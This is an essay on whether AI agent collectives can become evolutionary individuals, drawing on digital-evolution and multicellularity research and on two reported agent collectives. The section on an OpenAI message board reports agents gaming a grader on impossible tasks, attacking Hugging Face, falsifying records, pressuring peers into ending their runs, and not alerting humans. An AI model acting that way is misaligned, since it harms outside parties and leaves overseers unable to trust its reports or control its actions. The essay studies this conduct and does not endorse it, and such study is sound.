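| Oak tree | Yes | Yes | No goals in the usual sense |
| Transmissible dog cancer | Yes, as a lineage of cells | Hardly | No |
| Well-run company | Rarely | Yes | Partly |
| Twenty-fork team | No | Partly | Depends on its instructions |

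One new instruction could change the last entry, though the team would still have no offspring. Forks that aim to finish the program together may behave much like one agent, while forks that compete to finish first have conflicting goals.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, makes a similar point about humans and AI. Many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being single minds, and people and AI could think together more closely without becoming a new unit of selection. Shi describes five levels of integration:

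1. A person uses AI as a tool and could stop without changing any lasting habits of thought.
2. AI organises information for the person, who still sets the goals and judges the results.
3. The person and the AI develop stable routines in which each regularly responds to the other.
4. Shared records make their future behaviour depend on their history together.
5. They jointly maintain an understanding of events, use it in many kinds of thinking and revise it when it proves wrong.

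Shi thinks that some agents and workflows may reach the fourth level and that nobody has established a case of the fifth. The proposal suggests tests for the fifth level. It would be evidence of closer integration if a person's recollection changed the AI's record and the record later changed how the person remembered or reasoned. Frequent use alone would not be enough, since someone can depend completely on a navigation app that remains an outside aid.

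Shi's scale is for people working with AI, but it gives a rough idea of how closely the forks work together. Their shared store puts them near the fourth level, because what one fork does can depend on what another wrote earlier. They would come closer to the fifth if they kept a shared account of the program's faults, corrected it together, and used it to plan, test and explain their work. But how well a team works together doesn't determine whether it leaves successors. Even a team whose members work together rather badly could leave many if rival teams did worse.

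### What agents call themselves

Agents sometimes describe themselves as parts of a group, but this does not show that they form a new individual. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* summarises research by Douglas and colleagues in *The Artificial Self*, which found that a language model can identify with its weights, one running instance, its persona or its whole family of models. What it identifies with is easy to change, and even a conversation on an unrelated subject can shift it if the user has a particular theory of what AI systems are. These shifts also affect the model's behaviour, including decisions that matter for safety.

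In a related experiment, reported in *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, models rated different descriptions of an AI's identity, some of them deliberately incoherent. The models generally preferred the coherent descriptions, but an incoherent version of an identity called "Character" scored higher than a coherent one called "Collective". These ratings give little reason to think that models naturally see themselves as parts of a group, though preferences among written descriptions may not predict how agents behave when they work together.

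If a conversation can change how an agent describes itself, the description is weak evidence of how the agent reproduces. Two forks with the same weights and the same archive might call themselves "I" and "we" because they had read different messages. Agents can also copy such words from one another, as may have happened among the OpenAI agents that called themselves a swarm. People say "we" about football clubs and armies, which are not evolutionary individuals. Honeybee colonies reproduce as units without describing themselves.

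A self-description could still matter to evolution if it affected which teams left successors. Suppose one team's store includes a statement that every fork is part of a larger whole and should put the team first. If this led the forks to write better notes, and the company therefore copied their store more often, the statement would spread like any other useful instruction. An instruction to write better notes that didn't mention identity would spread the same way if it had the same effect.

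## What observations would show that a transition had happened?

A team's description of itself is weak evidence, so researchers would have to study how the team works, reproduces and responds to experimental changes. Software is easier to study this way than fossils, because an experimenter can record every event, alter one instruction and run the same history again. Even so, *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality* (Moreno and Ofria, 2019) describes transitions as hard to produce or detect in digital organisms.

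### Transitions among digital cells

Moreno and Ofria (2022), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, looked for fraternal transitions among small self-copying programs, which they call cells. Each world had 3,600 squares, each with room for one cell. A cell that had collected enough resource could place a daughter on a neighbouring square, killing any cell already there. The daughter either joined its parent's group or founded a new one, so every group began with a single cell. The cells' own programs controlled when a new group began, whereas in Goldsby's experiments the software started each new body.

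Moreno and Ofria ran 40 populations in each of four conditions, most for about 4,000 cell generations and 500 group generations. They screened for three traits: resource sharing within the group, reproductive division of labour, and self-destruction. To detect division of labour, they compared how much cells inside a group and cells at its edge reproduced. An inner cell can reproduce only by killing a member of its own group, while an outer cell can enlarge the group. Inner cells reproduced less in all four conditions. Cells also gave more resource to group members than to unrelated neighbours, even when the members were not their parents or offspring.

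To test whether a trait was useful, Moreno and Ofria replaced the instructions behind it with instructions that did nothing. They then ran 20 competitions between the altered strain and the original.

| What they disabled | Contests won by the original strain |
|---|---|
| Messages between cells | 20 of 20 |
| Sharing of resource | 20 of 20 |
| Self-destruction, in one strain | 18 of 20 |
| Self-destruction, in another strain | 20 of 20 |
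| Signals that arranged cells in thin strands | 6 of 20 |

The contests provided no evidence that the strands helped, even though the strands looked like a simple body plan. Self-destruction was useful despite looking wasteful. When Moreno and Ofria made cells die at random at the same rate instead, the original strains still won at least 18 of 20 contests, so it mattered which cells died and when.

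These results are limited because Moreno and Ofria picked the strains for looking promising, and they call them an "anecdotal sampling". They also note that self-destruction can evolve without a transition, because it helps relatives. The software made groups age and stop collecting resource. Moreno and Ofria's 2021 preprint calls this rule "heavy-handed" because it more or less forced groups to have a life cycle. The preprint proposes recognising a transition by resource sharing and by inner cells leaving reproduction to outer ones. West and colleagues set a stricter standard, which also requires that members can no longer reproduce outside the group.

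### Does the store carry the team's traits?

Biology suggests six tests for a collective of agents, and the first is inheritance. A parent–offspring regression can show that new teams resemble their parents. To find out whether the shared memory store causes this resemblance, researchers could swap copies of two teams' stores and change nothing else. If one team tests its code carefully and the other doesn't, the habit should move with the store and persist when the new teams have successors.

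The result could be misleading if the store contained fixes for one program instead of habits, because those fixes would help any team that worked on that program. Researchers should therefore give the teams unfamiliar programs. They should also keep the model's weights fixed between generations.

### Can a team and its forks have separate fitnesses?

For the second test, researchers would count how many successors each team leaves and measure how well its forks do alone. If teams left more successors over the generations while their forks did worse alone, this would look like fitness decoupling. Some biologists treat that pattern as a sign that a transition is complete, but Bourrat and colleagues argue that the fitness of a whole can never really separate from the fitness of its parts.

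Their reasoning is easiest to see with teams of a fixed size. If five teams of twenty forks become ten, then 100 forks become 200, so teams and forks have multiplied equally fast. Team sizes can also vary, provided that the mix of sizes settles down. Let C(t) be the number of teams at time t and m the average number of forks in a team. The number of forks is n(t) = mC(t), and once m stops changing,

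n(t + 1)/n(t) = mC(t + 1)/mC(t) = C(t + 1)/C(t)

Bourrat and colleagues prove the same result for a broad class of models in which groups grow, shrink, die and reproduce. A gap appears only if researchers measure the parts and the groups over different events. They might count cells inside a group but ignore the births and deaths of groups, or measure cells that cannot form groups. The *Pseudomonas* experimenters, for example, measured cells over only part of the mats' life cycle, because following them throughout was almost impossible.

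In a newer version of the idea, its defenders compare the group's fitness with the fitness its cells would have if they lived alone, which shows how far the cells have come to depend on one another. Bourrat and colleagues accept this as a useful measurement but deny that any fitness has moved from the cells to the group. In snowflake yeast, for example, long cells pack together well in clusters but do worse alone than round cells. Long cells would still spread in clusters if they also did better alone, so their weakness outside the cluster does not cause the cluster's success.

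The critics interpret the gap more convincingly. If later forks did worse alone, this would show that working in a team had favoured different habits from working alone, but not that the team had acquired a fitness of its own. The test would be especially misleading if researchers compared the tasks forks closed per hour with the successors teams left per month.

Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking instead for groups that escape a tradeoff their ancestors faced. In cyanobacteria, photosynthesis produces oxygen, which interferes with the enzyme that captures nitrogen. Some single-celled species therefore photosynthesise by day and capture nitrogen at night. *Anabaena* grows in chains, with specialised cells that capture nitrogen while the others photosynthesise, so it can do both at once. A team might show something similar if it closed more tasks and also left a better archive than earlier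 teams, which had improved one only by doing worse on the other.

### Can a fork still manage alone?

A worker honeybee can find food by itself but cannot found a colony, so the third test should measure work and reproduction separately. Researchers would take forks from the first teams and from teams many generations later. Each fork would get a private copy of its team's store, all the tools it needed and twenty times as long to finish the job. The researchers would then start a new team from each fork's record and see how well that team did.

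A steady loss of these abilities, especially the ability to found a good team, would be evidence for a transition. A fork's failure without its tools or notes would be much weaker evidence, since a new employee might also fail without the company's documentation. The forks' weights don't change, so any loss would have to come from the records they inherit. If clearing a fork's record restored its abilities, the model would still be capable of independent work, much as a *Volvox* somatic cell still has the genes for reproduction.

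### Does competition stay low without an operator?

An operator can prevent competition among forks by never copying individual forks. For the fourth test, researchers would remove that protection by letting software copy successful forks within each team, inside a sealed computer system. They would add a fork whose record led it to take credit for other forks' work, then track how common this habit became. If a team had its own inherited controls, the habit should stay rare for many generations but spread if researchers deleted the controls.

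The deletion is necessary because competition can be low for other reasons. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that each new yeast cluster passes through a single-cell stage when it breaks off, because of the way the cells are joined. The cells in a cluster are therefore usually clones, and the cluster needs no special adaptation against cheats. Similarly, if software restarted a team of agents from one snapshot every Monday, the team could show just as little competition without controlling it themselves.

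### Did selection among teams produce the trait?

Researchers could adapt Moreno and Ofria's contests as a fifth test. They would delete a review rule from half the copies of a store and let teams with and without the rule compete to leave successors. A win for the teams with the rule would show that it helps, but not how it became common, since an engineer could have written it recently. To show that selection among teams made it common, researchers would also need records that it spread because teams with it left more successors. It should spread less in a control group where software copies teams at random.

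Selection on individual forks can also produce heritable differences in the success of teams, so those differences alone would not show that a transition had happened. *Single-cell adaptations shape evolutionary transitions to multicellularity in green algae* concludes that selection on the traits of single cells can even form groups without any benefit to the group. Researchers should therefore also run a version of the experiment in which they reshuffle the forks' records among teams every week. A habit that spreads just as fast with reshuffling as without it probably helps individual forks whichever team they are in.

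How the experimenters reward the agents also affects the result. In the 2019 version of Moreno and Ofria's system, cells collected more resource if they coordinated. *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks* (2024) describes VitaNova, a system in which agents formed reproducing groups without any direct reward for cooperating or gathering. If forks did the same, it would be harder to dismiss the result as something the operator had rewarded. In Moreno and Ofria's later experiments, however, sharing evolved even in the two conditions that gave groups no advantage in collecting resource.

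More elaborate organisation is not good evidence of selection either. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, followed one evolving lineage through ten body forms and found only a loose relationship between how complex the forms were and how well adapted they were. A team with many specialised roles might likewise do no better than a simple one.

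### How hard is it to go back?

The first groups of cells could often return to single-celled life through one mutation. *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2014) proposes that groups become stable when their cells gain traits that help in a group but reduce the fitness of a cell living alone. It compares this to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. NASA's *How Did Multicellular Life Evolve?* (2017) gives the example of cell death in yeast. A cell living alone gains nothing by dying, but in a large cluster, dead cells act as weak links that let small pieces break off and reach places with more food.

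Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, turned the argument into a model. Suppose that conditions change to favour single cells. Let c be the initial disadvantage of staying in a group, and s the total benefit of the traits that cells have gained while living in groups. These traits keep a fifth of their benefit for group cells in the new conditions, but they harm any cell that leaves:

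- fitness of a cell in a group = 1 − c + s/5
- fitness of a cell that has left = 1 − s

| Benefit gained in groups (s), with c = 0.1 | Cell in a group | Cell that has left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Leaving is no longer advantageous once s exceeds 5c/6, which is about 0.083 here. In the simulations, populations that had spent longer in conditions favouring groups took longer to return to single cells. But with an initial disadvantage of 0.5, the populations didn't gain enough of these traits in time for the ratchet to make a difference.

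Mutations that turn group cells back into single cells can also become rarer. In simulations, the probability of switching evolved from 0.1 to about 0.001 while conditions favoured groups. The two processes can strengthen each other, because rarer switching gives group cells more time to gain useful traits, and those traits make switching back less worthwhile.

Real groups may be much easier to reverse. In *Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolutionary reversals to unicellularity*, Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018) put recently evolved multicellular yeast under strong selection against multicellularity. Every line quickly returned to single cells, and adding opposing selection for groups barely slowed the return. A lineage's history may still affect its evolution after it returns to single cells. *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2025)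 reports that a yeast lineage's earliest adaptations had lasting effects on its later evolution.

For the sixth test, researchers would take forks from successive generations of teams and start copying only those that worked best alone. They would count how many generations passed before the lone forks matched the original agent. If forks from later teams took longer, that would suggest a ratchet. Reloading the original agent from an old backup would not count as a reversal, because it replaces the evolved forks with their ancestor.

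Difficulty in going back could also come from ordinary technical lock-in. A company might find its teams hard to replace because all its files are in a format that only they use. A ratchet also doesn't prove that selection acts on teams, since one can arise in Libby and colleagues' model, which contains no groups that reproduce. Easy reversal doesn't rule out a transition either. *Dictyostelium* must return to single life to feed in a new place, so a ratchet would harm it.

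### An experiment with twenty-fork teams

One experiment could combine most of these tests. A company starts sixteen teams of twenty forks. All the forks run the same weights, but different agents wrote each team's store. Every week, each team gets random jobs from one pool. Each Friday, software closes the four teams that failed the most jobs and replaces them with offspring of randomly chosen survivors. Each new team inherits its parent's archive and the working record of one randomly chosen fork. Sixteen control teams follow the same schedule, but software closes four of them at random.

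Keeping every team at twenty forks avoids a problem in counting offspring. Gardner describes one group that leaves twelve offspring in four groups of three, and another that leaves twelve in three groups of four. The two are equally successful if biologists count individual offspring, but the first is more successful if they count groups.

After twenty weeks, the researchers exchange stores between pairs of teams. In this invented result, they measure how often forks test a change before they close a task:

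| | Team A's store | Team B's store |
|---|---|---|
| Forks from team A | 80% | 40% |
| Forks from team B | 70% | 30% |

Changing the store shifts the result by 40 percentage points, while changing the forks shifts it by 10, so the habit depends mainly on the store. Suppose instead that each team scored 80% with its own store and 40% with the other team's. The forks and the store would then seem to have adapted to each other, and the whole team would be a better candidate for the evolutionary individual than the store alone. Before concluding this, the researchers would have to check that the forks could read the other team's files.

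Next, the researchers remove the store from some teams and give others a read-only copy of Monday's store. The difference between these two groups shows how much the inherited notes matter. Comparing the read-only teams with teams that have a live store shows how much the forks gain from new notes during the week. They also isolate forks from the first and last generations, and withdraw the operator's controls on competition.

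Three hypotheses about the swarm make different predictions. If it is a mere group, the forks work side by side and pass on little that matters. If it is a well-engineered tool, people design the team's organisation and keep it working. If it is an evolving individual, inherited differences between teams affect which teams leave successors, and the members have come to depend on the team and on controls it inherits.

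| | Mere group | Well-engineered tool | Evolving individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the stores | Little lasting change | Useful notes or rules may move, but differences last only if people maintain them | Team traits move with the store, or depend on matching forks and store, and persist in successors |
| Remove the store | Small loss | Possibly a large loss | Large loss |
| Isolate the forks | They manage alone | They may fail, but later forks do no worse than early ones | Later forks do worse than early ones, especially as founders |
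| Withdraw the operator's controls | Competition grows | Competition grows unless engineers built in a safeguard | Inherited controls limit it, and selection among teams can improve them |
| Let teams compete for many generations | No more change than in the control teams | Improvement comes from engineers' updates | Traits that help teams leave successors spread faster than in the control teams |
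| Observe coordination on one day | Can be good | Good | Good |

A real team could fit two of these descriptions. If a company developed its tools by repeatedly copying the best teams, the teams might start to evolve while their forks could still function alone. That would show selection among teams, but not a completed transition.

Good coordination fits all three hypotheses. Forks in a mere group may coordinate because they have the same weights and read the same notes. In a tool, they may follow an engineer's rules, and in an evolving individual, they may follow rules that spread because earlier teams that used them left more successors. The logs from one day's work could look identical in all three cases. In the earlier experiment on unprompted coordination, one added clause made nearly all the agents check the store again, without any inheritance or selection. A high score on Krakauer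 and colleagues' measures of self-prediction would also be ambiguous, because an engineer can build a predictable team too.

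## How far have existing agent collectives gone?

Engineers build agent collectives to get work done, so existing ones offer far more evidence about organisation than about reproduction. Anthropic designed every part of one collective, while another formed when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found one another and organised themselves.

### A lead agent and its helpers

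Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers questions by searching the web and a user's files. A lead agent makes a plan, starts three to five subagents in parallel and gives each a different part of the question. It combines their findings into a report and can start more subagents if something is missing. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

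The subagents start fresh rather than as forks of the lead agent, so the lead agent has to explain each task in detail. When its instructions were vague, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them until the whole batch had finished. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic dealt with this by writing rules into the prompts, such as using one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison.

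On Anthropic's own research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the work and found the answer, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

The gain required many more tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The extra tokens may account for much of the improvement. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fairer comparison would give the single agent four times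 its usual number of tokens. The figures also come from the system's own developer and are based on mid-2025 models. Anthropic considered most programming work a poor fit for such teams because fewer parts of it can be done at the same time.

Little of the team needs to outlast the task. The lead agent saves its plan to an outside memory, but only in case its context is cut off after 200,000 tokens. The user keeps the finished report. Some improvements do reach later agents. Anthropic had one agent try out a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, and later agents that used the new description completed their tasks in 40% less time. A better description helps every later team equally, so it creates no differences between teams for selection to act on.

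### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret code. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for help and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in software they all used.

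*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test graded their answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

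These agents weren't forks either. About 95% of them ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, but each had its own task and built up its own record. They became a group only when they found the board, which served as a live shared store.

The board's founder had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. The founder decided to let the newcomer take over the research and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. This handover was the closest thing to forking on the board, because it moved part of one agent's working record into another. But OpenAI had started the newcomer independently, and the founder kept running and later repeated one of the other agents' experiments.

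The successor became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything". While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, though its share fell from about 20% to about 5% as other coordinators became more active. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

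The agents put most of their work into several large projects to make the grader accept answers to impossible tasks. Agents with identical tasks formed small teams, and others chose a "lane" within a larger project. They named owners for shared files and posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate checked how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. The system worked less well when an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

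New practices also spread. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who wrote them. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one reader seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

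Wijk and colleagues think the agents used the board to achieve things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even over a very long run. Much of the effort was probably unnecessary. The agents worked out how to produce the secret codes within hours, but they believed the grader would also read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's grader never did so. Agents can therefore coordinate impressively toward a mistaken goal, which is another reason not to treat such coordination as evidence of adaptation.

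### Agents that gave up their runs

Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, or end its run, while the results helped only the others. The coordinator told some long-running agents to act as recruiters, and they tried to persuade agents with little budget left to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while giving the board useful information. In an early case, an agent agreed to try something that might be irreversible and report back. It never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

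Recruiters could be insistent. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had already seen their secret code in a way they thought would disqualify them. One poisoned agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The poisoned agent's reasoning ended up favouring going ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it did. A second poisoned agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but eventually concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

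Other agents declined. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, then decided the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit to the board. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. Another agent judged the activity against Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it. A third vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea.

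Such refusals were rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack joined in. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

### How reliable is this account?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had records from about 1,300 agents and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were fragments of files. They estimate that the records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. OpenAI removed some technical and numerical details and allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. The investigators say that, apart from what they explicitly note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

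The amount of material was a bigger problem. Nobody could read it all in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, and they could not rule out that it deliberately misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The number of messages is therefore much more certain than why the agents helped one another.

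### Were the sacrificed runs soma?

The agents on the board had no germ line. Neither the agents that kept running nor the coordinator left more copies than the agents that gave up. An agent that ended its run so that others could learn something therefore resembled soma only in that it worked for the others and left no descendants. A worker bee that dies defending its nest can affect the next generation because the queen goes on laying eggs, but a sacrifice on the board only made one run end sooner than the others.

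Many of the volunteers also had little to lose, because they were close to the end of their budgets or believed that they had already failed. The agent that withdrew its own experiment had more to lose, since it thought it had a good chance of passing. By Hamilton's rule, even a distant relative should help if it loses almost nothing by helping, so such help is poor evidence of an unusually close bond.

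Reciprocity may explain some of the cooperation. An agent that shared a discovery could hope to benefit from what others discovered later, and a few agents made explicit trades. The investigators used a model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and each agent could have several. By this classification, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or a similar motive. The investigators did not check the classifications closely.

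But reciprocity explains sharing better than it explains sacrifice, because an agent whose run is over cannot benefit from a returned favour. Some agents noted in their reasoning that an experiment would help only the others and carried it out anyway. Wijk and colleagues also saw no sign of agents trying to free-ride on others' work, which would be surprising if each agent had been pursuing only its own advantage.

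Training could explain help that brings no return. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases. Patel (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that agents had begun exchanging messages through the same shared software by 12 May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. Messaging raised their scores, so training would have reinforced it. Agents might then have helped strangers in July because helping had earned rewards in May. Patel's account is second-hand, and Wijk and colleagues did not study the training, but this explanation fits the sacrifices better than reciprocity does.

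Imitation and obedience probably contributed too. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that it "should obey collective". An agent that reads many messages in which others accept assignments may accept one itself, even if it has no lasting preference for the group. These explanations could all be partly true, and none requires selection among collectives.

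### Did a swarm identity spread?

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests a further explanation. Some messages on the board called the agents a swarm. An agent that read them might start to describe itself as a member and then write messages that encouraged others to do the same. Since a model's description of itself can change how it behaves, agents with this identity might be quicker to accept assignments, copy one another and put the group first. The identity would then spread from agent to agent, somewhat like a virus.

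A reader of the post objected that the agents had probably helped one another hoping for help with their own tasks, because training rewards each agent for its own success. The author replied that both explanations could be right. One agent had reasoned that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a method everyone could use. That fits the objection, while the references to a swarm fit the original hypothesis. The discussion relied on a few extracts from an OpenAI presentation, too few to settle the matter.

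The later investigation gives some reason to think the identity could have arisen without spreading through messages. The founder, which had seen the board grow from nothing, concluded that the other agents were a collective. Another agent described what it had found as a "huge distributed agent swarm" and immediately considered joining. Copies of one model may simply choose similar words in a similar situation, although the second agent could have picked up the wording from the board.

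The post proposed checking whether collective language became more common over time, and whether the agents that used it were also more willing to put the group first. None of the twelve searches Wijk and colleagues ran across all the records looked for this. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give new agents copies of the same harmless message board, replace "swarm" with "other agents" in half of the copies, and compare how often the agents gave up their own tasks to help.

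### Did any board leave descendants?

Patel describes the events at OpenAI as three successive "civilizations", each of which emerged after the previous one disappeared. The July board seems to have inherited nothing from the board before it, so the two do not seem to be successive generations. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared software with a fresh copy, which erased the earlier messages. The founder of the new main board did not know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier.

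The boards may have resembled each other because their agents ran on the same model and faced similar problems. Training could also allow inheritance, since it can turn what agents do into lasting changes in the weights. But a model trained on the runs of many groups blends their contributions, much as pooling cells did in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, so the next group would not inherit from any one parent.

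Something closer to inheritance happened after 13 July, when a later set of agents rediscovered the main board and began signing their messages too. The practice had passed through a shared store to agents that had not invented it. This resembles the team of forks that starts from last week's archive on Monday. The board gained new members but did not produce a second board. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the later agents, so it isn't known how much else they adopted.

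The two boards of 8 July competed in a sense, because the main one quickly attracted far more agents than the earlier one. This was differential growth without reproduction. OpenAI says it has since deactivated the research model. The investigators did not examine whether the model had contributed to other models indirectly, for example by generating training data.

### Scores on the six tests

The table adds the Minecraft groups described earlier for comparison.

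| Test | Anthropic's research system | OpenAI agents' message board | Minecraft groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the store carry a team's traits to its successors? | Not measured | Not measured, though later agents adopted signatures | Partly: a copied store helped new groups, but there was only one parent store |
| Do successive teams escape a trade-off that limited earlier ones? | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
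| Do later members do worse alone, especially as founders? | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Do inherited controls keep competition low? | Not measured | Not measured, though agents made their own rules | Not measured |
| Did selection among teams produce their traits? | No: engineers designed and revised the system | No evidence: no board left offspring | No: nobody selected among the groups |
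| Is it hard for members to return to living alone? | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Many of the message board's agents had failed alone, but that doesn't justify a better score on the third test. Any agent would have failed the impossible tasks, and these agents had begun work alone and used the board for only a few days.

On the second test, the board did help agents overcome a limit that each faced alone. An agent stops running soon after it submits its answer, so it cannot both finish its task and study what happens next. With a board, one agent could submit while others waited for information from it. This is a little like *Anabaena*, whose cells divide two incompatible jobs between them, but the agents worked out their solution in a few days rather than evolving it over many generations.

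The board's most interesting result is on the fourth test. Its agents invented their own holds, vetoes and signatures and recorded them where later agents could find them, whereas an operator supplies the rules in the twenty-fork team. Nobody has tested whether these rules would limit competition if agents could gain copies of themselves by breaking them. The later agents' use of signatures only hints at inheritance, because agents on the same model might have reinvented the practice. Researchers could test for inheritance by giving one group a copy of the old board and another an empty one, inside a sealed system, and comparing the rules each group adopted.
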